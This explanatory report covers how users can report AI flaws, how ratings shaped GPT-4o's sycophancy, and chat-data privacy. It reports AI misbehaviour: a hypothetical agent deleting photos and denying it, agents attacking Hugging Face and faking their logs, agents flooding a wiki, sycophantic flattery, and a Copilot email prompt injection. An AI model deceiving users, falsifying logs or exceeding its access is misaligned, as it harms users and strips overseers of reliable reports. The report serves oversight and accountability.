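Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants people to stop using generative AI altogether. He wrote *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) on 9 September, after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus thinks the probability of extinction is low but the probability of dystopia is high. He takes seriously the risk of AI-designed pathogens, wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

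He argues that the labs admit they are doing something dangerous, have no serious plan for making it safe and never asked the public's permission. The government doesn't have a plan either. He concludes that a boycott may be necessary as a last resort, lasting until the labs put things right. Until then, he thinks they should stop building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust to follow instructions.

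Unlike QuitGPT, this campaign targets frontier AI risk, and it wouldn't send one lab's customers to another. But it would be much harder to join, because some people would lose paid work if they gave up every chatbot. It's also hard to tell whether labs have met the demand, since people disagree about how much reliability is enough. Marcus wants the industry to consider abandoning large language models as its core technology, which would be harder for any lab than amending its contract was for OpenAI.

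Marcus expects critics to ask about China. If American customers weaken American labs while Chinese companies continue, the boycott may change who builds the most dangerous systems without preventing them from being built. He quotes the commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin, who wrote that it is "meaningless for the US to self-regulate when China continues advancing". He answers that the United States should make a deal with China. He also cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that labs using China as their excuse should first be very sure that China would build such systems anyway. Thompson doubts that the Chinese government wants an AI it can't control.

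The China objection matters only if the boycott is very successful. Losing 0.1% of its revenue wouldn't put OpenAI behind a Chinese rival, but it wouldn't noticeably slow OpenAI down either. If a boycott were big enough to slow the American labs, the objection would be serious. A deal between the US and China would answer it if both countries kept to it. But only the US government could negotiate that deal, and Marcus turns to consumers because he has "frankly lost faith" in that government.

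## Reporting a model's misbehaviour

A flaw report from just one user can lower frontier AI risk if the flaw is serious and someone at the lab can find its cause.

### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines four of the terms that reporting forms use for what can go wrong. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy can be implicit, so a user doesn't have to find the exact rule that the system broke. An incident is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A vulnerability is security specialists' term for the same thing, which they use for threats to software.

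Suppose a hospital's agent can delete patient records without asking anyone. This is a hazard while all the records are intact. If an outsider can trigger the deletion by emailing the hospital hidden instructions, it is also a vulnerability. Once records are lost, the hospital has an incident. The term "flaw" covers the problem at every stage.

The choice of word matters because many channels accept only one kind of report. OpenAI, for example, has one form for vulnerabilities and another for content that breaks its rules.

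### From the user's screen to a fix

The user first has to notice the problem. This is easy if a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison, but much harder if an agent claims to have finished a job it never did. The user then needs to record what happened before closing the session, because the company may update the product at any time.

Someone at the lab has to triage the report, judging how urgent it is and passing it to the right team. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to do this they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model. Most forms ask only for the model's name, but Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and is available on its own website and inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Security researchers also warned that many similar reports with slightly different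 prompts could flood a reporting system, so a campaign that asks 1,000 people to send the same complaint may slow triage.

An engineer then tries to reproduce the fault. AI output varies, so a prompt that triggers the fault once may not trigger it the next time. If an agent fails in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries ten times has a 40% chance of seeing it fail (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). It takes 59 attempts to raise this chance to 95%. If the report leaves out the exact prompt or settings, the engineer may be testing conditions in which the agent never fails.

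A lab might fix a fault by blocking a dangerous command, making the agent ask for confirmation or retraining the model, though retraining may only make the failure rarer. Users often can't tell which version of a model they are using, so when a fault stops appearing, they may not know whether the lab has fixed it or they have just been lucky.

Other labs' models may have the same flaw, because some attacks work on many models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Unless an outside coordinator passes the report on, the user has to write to each company separately.

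### An agent that deletes files and then denies it

Suppose a photographer asks a desktop agent to move duplicate pictures to an archive folder without deleting anything. An hour later, 212 pictures are missing. The agent reports that it moved them all, but its activity log contains a delete command.

The deletion is a damaging accident, but the denial is more relevant to loss of control, because people who supervise agents partly rely on the agents' own accounts of what they did. The denial may have an innocent cause. During a long task, the record of the deletion can drop out of the text available to the model, which then answers from what is left. It would be more worrying if the model still had the record and gave a false answer anyway. The lab needs the full log to tell these cases apart.

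A useful report could look like this:

| Part of the report | What the photographer sends |
|---|---|
| System | Model, version, desktop app, operating system |
| Session | Date, time, country and session number |
| Request | The exact prompt, including "delete nothing" |
| Expected result | All 212 pictures in the archive folder |
| Actual result | The pictures are in neither folder, nor in the bin |
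| Evidence | The log with the delete command, and the conversation with the denial |
| Repeat attempts | Ten runs on copies, with deletions in four and a denial after three of those |
| Harm | Two days of paid work lost |
| Publicity | Nothing posted yet |

Before repeating the task, the photographer should cut off the agent's access to the original pictures and use copies in a separate folder. Four failures in ten attempts is a rough measurement, and the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%. It is still very useful to the engineer, because if the rate is about 40%, five attempts have a 92% chance of showing the fault at least once. The photographer should also remove passwords and clients' names from the log.

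A message that reads, "Your agent deleted my photos and lied about it!" may get the user a refund from customer support, but an engineer can't tell from it which model was involved, or even whether the user had asked it to delete something.

A viral post with a screenshot of the denial could get an executive's attention within hours, but it usually lacks the details of a report, and a screenshot is easy to fake. Posting can also do harm if the flaw helps people misuse the system. Longpre and colleagues note that many people publish jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. A post about deleted photos carries little of this risk and may warn other customers. The photographer could reasonably send the report first and post later, especially if the lab doesn't reply.

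A good report may also be useful after the problem is fixed. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that alter records or hide a change to code. Its researchers argue that concrete cases like these let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The case of the photographer's folder could likewise become a test that every later version of the agent has to pass.

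### What companies agree to look at

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, from the big labs to makers of small apps. It found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model developers were typically among the clearest about which reports they accept.

Where companies did address AI flaws, they strongly favoured traditional security problems.

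| Type of flaw | Share of policies that accept it |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| False statements presented as fact | 17% |

The researchers also looked at 320 publicly recorded incidents involving these companies, most of which concerned harmful or false content. Ordinary users are therefore most likely to find the kinds of flaw that companies are least willing to accept through these channels. Companies have some reason for this, since an engineer can often close a security hole with one change, while jailbreaks come in many variations. But a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon matters far more for frontier AI risk than most security holes.

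Some labs have widened their bug bounty programmes. In July 2025, Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and Meta's covered only privacy and security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which can pay people who report harmful behaviour by AI agents. The report must show "plausible and material harm", so the photographer might qualify if the agent was OpenAI's. General jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI runs private programmes for particular risks, such as biological ones.

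OpenAI's programme accepts reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule spares its staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some dangerous flaws. If an agent reads a million web pages a day and 1,000 of them contain an attack that works 1% of the time, about ten attacks will succeed each day.

A user without a reproducible case can use the ordinary feedback form. Pressing thumbs-down is quicker but doesn't show what went wrong. Telling the agent plainly in the chat what it did may also help, since OpenAI has tested a way of finding unknown misbehaviour from users' replies. Sheahan (2026) explains in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only across the full range of real use.

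### The FLARE-AI study and its form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies, incident databases and other organisations. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14 were academics. Security researchers tried early versions of a new reporting form on real flaws they had found.

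Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine had a way to make reports public, and eight had arrangements for sharing them with other organisations. The shortest form, OpenAI's vulnerability form, had 7 fields, and the longest, run by the research organisation MITRE, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, so a private user is even less likely to find the right one.

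In the consultation, people who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive the reports wanted a lot of detail. The researchers' form, FLARE-AI, has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. Later questions depend on the answers. Users also rate the harm to individuals and to society separately, because a flaw that is minor for one person can be serious if millions run into it.

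The finished report is in a standard format that recipients' software can read. The user can download it or have the system send it to any of dozens of labs, agencies and databases. The system doesn't keep a copy by default, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

FLARE-AI makes it easier to notify several labs at once, but it can't make any of them respond. The study doesn't measure whether people report more flaws when they use it, or whether labs fix those flaws sooner. Will Knight writes in the AI Lab newsletter that a bill in the US House of Representatives would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for flaw reports and run a central database.

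### Official channels and public databases

Under California's SB 53, members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the online portal for these reports.

Few users will ever have something that qualifies. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

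- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this

For the last of these, Goodwin adds that the behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The photographer's agent meets none of these conditions. In OpenAI's July incident, some 700 agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even that incident "did not meet the threshold", a Cal OES official told a hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local.

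A public report that does qualify may still go unread. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review those from the public (Counsel Stack). The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and Cal OES's duty to publish anonymised summaries only begins on 1 January 2027, so the public can't yet see how many reports have arrived or what the office did with them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so these choices may affect more than one state.

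Outsiders can also check whether labs keep the promises in their published safety frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish. One of the missing assessments concerned loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This kind of complaint requires careful reading but no access to the model.

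In the European Union, Article 85 of the AI Act allows anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act to complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to order a remedy. A user complaining about an agent's behaviour would have to argue that a company broke a rule in the Act, since bad behaviour by an agent isn't necessarily an infringement. This right has applied only since August 2026, so little is known about how authorities use such complaints.

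Labs that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise to give users clear channels for reporting serious incidents. The labs must report these incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

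The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepts consumer complaints about unfair or deceptive business practices. The photographer would have good grounds for a complaint if the company had advertised that its agent never deletes files without asking. The FTC uses complaints to look for patterns and doesn't settle individual disputes. *WIRED* obtained 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the agency had received by August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters, such as trouble cancelling a subscription, but a few described serious psychological harm.

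Public databases collect cases for researchers and journalists. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering events through the end of 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, but the database mainly gathers cases that have appeared in the news. The AI Vulnerability Database also accepts reports of hazards and vulnerabilities, which may suit a user whose case hasn't been in the news.

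The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles into incidents and hazards, but it has no public submission form. Its labels are not always reliable. The OECD's entry *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is labelled "AI hazard", but according to the explanation beside one of its articles, that article describes neither an incident nor a hazard. None of these databases can require a lab to fix a model, but a record of 50 similar cases makes it harder for a lab to dismiss the next one as a fluke.

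### Reports that had an effect, and reports that went unanswered

Some outside reports have clearly led companies to change their products. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an email with hidden instructions could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data, even if nobody clicked anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the researchers described it publicly in June. The fix was relevant to frontier AI risk because the same kind of attack could do far more damage through agents with more authority.

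Outsiders have also forced a lab to admit misbehaviour it had kept quiet about. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Disclosure can help outsiders spot a danger, but it doesn't contain a model.

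Both reports came from people with technical skills, and the wiki report also got press coverage. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 in response to complaints from many ordinary users. A well-documented report from one unknown customer probably has a smaller chance of success, though it takes much less work than reconstructing a wiki.

Some reports get no useful answer. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that found a way to attack several commercial language systems with a single invisible character. The team received little response, and most of the providers didn't fix the problem at the time. In other studies, people who hunt for software flaws complained of slow replies, arguments over severity and very little feedback.

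These accounts show that companies ignore or delay some reports, but not how often. Labs could fairly easily publish how many reports they receive, answer and act on each year. Without those figures, nobody can replace the invented 1% chance of a fix in the earlier example with a measured one.

### Legal risks for people who test AI

A customer who describes what an agent did during normal use takes little legal risk. They can safely repeat the task on copied files, for example. Deliberately trying to make an agent break into somebody else's server could be illegal and would almost certainly violate the lab's terms of service, even if the aim is to warn the lab. OpenAI's programme also requires people who test connections between its agents and other services to follow those services' terms.

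A company could sue even good-faith researchers or close their accounts, and they might be prosecuted for breaking a rule they overlooked. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. This policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it's unclear whether it covers testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice, which may not count as security research. US copyright law also exempts some research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe these exemptions as limited.

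A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who follow agreed rules. Some companies include one in their disclosure policies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and other researchers, proposed that labs go further and protect good-faith testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, and a lab would be less safe if it couldn't suspend people who ask for help with a bioweapon. The proposal partly answers this objection by protecting only people who follow rules on disclosure and avoid causing harm. These conditions make sense for most flaws, but a lab could reasonably ask people who test for the most dangerous ones to register first.

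Child sexual abuse material needs special care because possessing it can be a crime, even for someone who wants to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this. Users shouldn't save the material or attach it to a flaw report. They should contact a specialised hotline, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and follow its instructions.

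### Misbehaviour that users never see

Some of the most serious misbehaviour happens inside labs before customers can use a model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Users had no access to that model. They also had no access to Astra in August, when OpenAI paused some work on it before its release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company thought Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

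In the July incident, Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, KQED reports. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Outside investigators learned this because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had handled the incident.

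Most of what the public knows about such behaviour comes from the labs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own safety documents, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to notice. Anthropic's share may be large simply because it publishes more.

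Users can sometimes find a milder form of the same problem after release. One of the two models in the July attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was unreleased. If a customer's agent repeatedly got round a block on a website, a report with full logs could help the lab check whether behaviour seen in its tests also occurs in ordinary use. While a model is still in training, usually only the lab's employees can report misbehaviour. SB 53 legally protects them when they do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

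## How ratings and chat data shape later models

Labs receive far more ratings than flaw reports, because pressing thumbs-up takes a second and a good report can take an afternoon. A lab can use these ratings to train later models. It can also train on unrated conversations, unless the user has opted out in the settings.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model already trained on a huge amount of text, then trains it on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

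The score combines several reward signals. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and a third whether users like it. Ratings usually feed into the third signal in four steps.

1. A user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the lab stores the rating together with the conversation.
2. The lab trains a second model, called a reward model, on a large number of stored ratings. The reward model learns to predict how likely users are to approve of an answer. The lab needs these predictions because the model in training will write answers that nobody has rated.
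3. During reinforcement learning, the prediction becomes part of each answer's score, with a weight that the lab chooses.
4. The trained model writes more answers like the ones people approved of.

Suppose someone asks a model whether their business plan is any good, and it can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The lab's main signal, which measures accuracy and usefulness, gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.5. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the trained model ideally gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), where a smaller β lets training change the model more. The table assumes that both answers were equally likely before this training and that β is 0.1.

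| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer's score | Flattering answer's score | How often the trained model is candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 38% |

Nobody at this lab decided that the model should flatter people. They only added a second signal, which took weight away from the first.

OpenAI also uses ratings to decide which models to release. Before a launch, it gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. It then looks at their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product.

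### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by the next day all ChatGPT users of the model had it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. These included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

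The new version was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had some warning of this. Some of its expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, thought this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to check. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

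OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every chat. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up and said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

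Users' ratings in the test favoured the new model, but users' complaints after the launch helped to get it withdrawn. The two differed probably because a rating records how someone feels about a single answer, while the people who complained had noticed a pattern over many answers. In its first statement, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Ratings probably weren't the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the new rating signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

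OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to its testers' judgement. It also said it would let volunteers try some models early, announce even subtle updates, and change how it uses feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction. The promise most relevant to frontier AI risk was to block a launch over bad behaviour, including deception, even when A/B test results look good.

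### Why people reward flattery, and what it does to them

The A/B result fits a wider pattern. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. For one set of questions, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of them, but the models took the poster's side in 51% on average.

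The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

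Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Some described the replies as "objective" or "fair" when the model had only repeated their own view. A lab that trained on these ratings would reinforce replies that leave people worse at settling their conflicts.

These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, added a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). They asked 500 people to talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Afterwards, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic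 one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot each had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The effect is small, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship. It could still add up across hundreds of millions of users.

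Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that people punish candour but don't reward extra flattery. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four different sets of instructions and first tested how often each version was right when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to improve emails they had written.

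Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though it was instructed to be respectful. They rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly, so worse emails don't explain the accurate version's lower ratings. If these findings hold for other models, a lab gains little approval by making its chatbot more flattering, but loses some by making it more honest.

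### What a careful rater should reward

Most of the harm in these experiments falls on the user and the people around them, and is far from catastrophic. The experiments matter for frontier AI risk because approval can teach a model to make its work look good. If the photographer had given the agent's cheerful report a thumbs-up before looking for the missing pictures, the rating would have rewarded a false account. Millions of similar ratings could train agents whose reports people can't rely on.

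The most useful habit is to check an answer before rating it, because a rating given straight away mostly measures how convincing the answer was. Someone who can't check an answer, such as one about an unfamiliar area of tax law, could leave it unrated.

A careful rater gives a thumbs-up to an answer that corrects a mistaken assumption in the question, or that keeps to a true statement when the user objects without giving a reason. An agent that admits it couldn't finish a task and explains what went wrong also deserves one, although the user is probably annoyed. Unearned praise, false claims of success and sudden agreement under pressure deserve a thumbs-down, even when the tone is pleasant. Refusals need some thought, because a thumbs-down for a sensible refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen would push later models toward answering such requests.

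One rating has very little influence. If one in 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users rates one answer a week, OpenAI receives 12 million ratings a week, and a careful user's rating is one 12-millionth of them. That rating can still add a little, even if it doesn't push the total past a threshold.

The share of careful raters needed to offset a preference for flattery depends on how strong that preference is. Suppose ordinary users' approval rate is *g* higher for flattering answers than for candid ones, and a share *c* of all raters is careful, always approving of the candid answer and never of the flattering one. The two answers get equal approval when *g*(1 − *c*) = *c*, or *c* = *g*/(1 + *g*). If *g* is 10 percentage points, one rater in 11 needs to be careful. If it is 40 points, as in the business-plan example, two in seven do.

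One in 11 would be more than a million careful ratings a week, which no individual can supply. But that share is far below a majority, because careful raters are consistent and the others are nearly evenly divided. A rating also counts for more when fewer ratings affect the same decision. In an A/B test with 100,000 ratings, each would have 120 times its usual weight. Users often can't tell whether they are in such a test, so it makes sense to rate carefully every time.

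Rating an answer also reduces the user's privacy. When a user rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic first separates the conversation from the user's ID, but the text may still contain a name or an address. A user who discusses an illness with a chatbot might therefore decide not to rate its answers.

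### What the labs do with chats by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training.

Until 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the large labs. It trained on consumer chats only if the user had switched this on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic presented training on chats as the user's choice. Existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude. Wheeler classes the new system as opt-out, because Anthropic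 may use the chats unless the user turns the setting off. For users who allowed training, Anthropic also extended data retention from 30 days to five years. The change applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed.

The three best-known chatbots now have these rules for personal accounts:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that stops training | In "Data controls" | In "Privacy Settings" | "Keep Activity" |
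| How long the company keeps chats if training is on | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years for training, in de-identified form | 18 months, unless the user changes this |
| How long if training is off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| What a rating adds | The whole conversation, possibly for training | The whole conversation, for up to 5 years | Up to 24 hours of chats, for up to 3 years |

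The table leaves out several exceptions. OpenAI may train on a conversation the user has rated even if that user has opted out, according to Notebookcheck, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a similar rule for feedback. Google also keeps, for up to three years, chats that its human reviewers have read, even if the user deletes them. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a possible breach of its rules, the company can keep the text for two years and the score those systems gave it for seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes a May 2025 US federal court order that required OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* still makes an exception to deletion for legal obligations.

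Opting out can't undo past training. OpenAI applies the choice only to new conversations. Anthropic also stops using old ones in future training, but it doesn't remove them from finished models or from training runs already under way. A user who wants to opt out should therefore do it before typing anything sensitive. For a single private question, a user can keep the chat out of training without changing the main setting by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude.

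Some users cannot opt out. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, found no apparent opt-out when Meta announced in May that it would use conversations with Meta AI to improve its systems. Meta has also used these chats to select advertisements since December 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that users could avoid this only by no longer using the assistant. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at Berkeley, told PolitiFact that Americans have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training, unlike people in Britain, Switzerland or South Korea.

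Business accounts usually have better data terms than personal ones. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces by default, and Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its commercial customers. A nurse who pastes notes into a personal account at work may therefore let a lab train on notes that the hospital's own account would have excluded from training.

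### What opting out does to the risk

Opting out is an easy decision for privacy. It takes a minute, is free, and reduces the number of people and systems that handle the user's words. The effect of opting out on frontier AI risk is much harder to work out, because labs use the same chats to make models both more capable and safer.

In August 2025, Anthropic said that users' data would help it detect scams and abuse and make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* also lists better general capabilities and safety as benefits of sharing data. Better coding could help a model attack computer systems, though improved detection could stop someone who tries to use it that way. Neither company says how much of the data goes to each purpose.

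Opting out of Claude's training seems to hinder capability work more than safety work. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat for safety review, the company may use it to train models that detect misuse, even if the user has opted out. Opting out therefore withholds a user's ordinary coding sessions but not the conversations most useful for catching criminals.

But ordinary chats can also reveal failures that no filter flags. OpenAI's method of finding unknown misbehaviour from users' replies needs real conversations in which something went wrong. If people who opt out are unusually alert to such failures, and the company can't use their chats, it loses some of its best evidence. Similarly, if everyone who values candour stopped giving feedback, the reward model would learn only from the remaining users.

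One person's chats are about a billionth of what ChatGPT users write, and models learn less and less from each additional piece of data. So a user who opts out gains some privacy but probably has a negligible effect on frontier AI risk, and nobody knows whether that effect is good or bad. AI risk therefore gives people who are comfortable sharing their chats no strong reason to stop.

### Withholding data as a group

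A larger group of users might have some power over a lab. In 2019 the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and colleagues studied the data strike, in which many people withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a technology company. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as a kind of digital boycott. Vincent's team simulated such strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products. In such simulations, researchers remove some users' data, retrain the system and measure how much worse its suggestions become.

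*Data Leverage* (Vincent and others, 2020) returns to the idea and suggests that organisers could predict a strike's effect from learning curves, which show how a system's performance depends on the amount of training data. As an invented example, suppose a model's error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. Losing a tenth of the data would then raise the error by only about 1%, and losing half would raise it by about 7%. On any curve that flattens out, a strike has to be very large before the company notices.

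A data strike against a frontier lab would face further problems. Chats are only part of the training data. King and colleagues note that developers have also copied most of the English-language web and signed licensing deals with publishers, so a lab could replace some of what it loses. *Data Leverage* adds that a strike's success depends on whether the law can force companies to delete or retrain models already trained on the strikers' data. Without such a law, a strike would only affect future models. But a data strike needs little organisation, and people can keep using a chatbot with training switched off.

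Other research considers groups that coordinate changes to the data they share. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes a general framework for this that Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2023. A group controls a share α of the data, and everyone else supplies the rest. Each training step changes the model by α times the change the group's data would produce alone, plus (1 − α) times the change everyone else's data would produce alone. The critical mass is the smallest α at which the group achieves a chosen level of success. The one careful rater in 11 is a critical mass in this sense, because honest ratings can also work as coordinated action.

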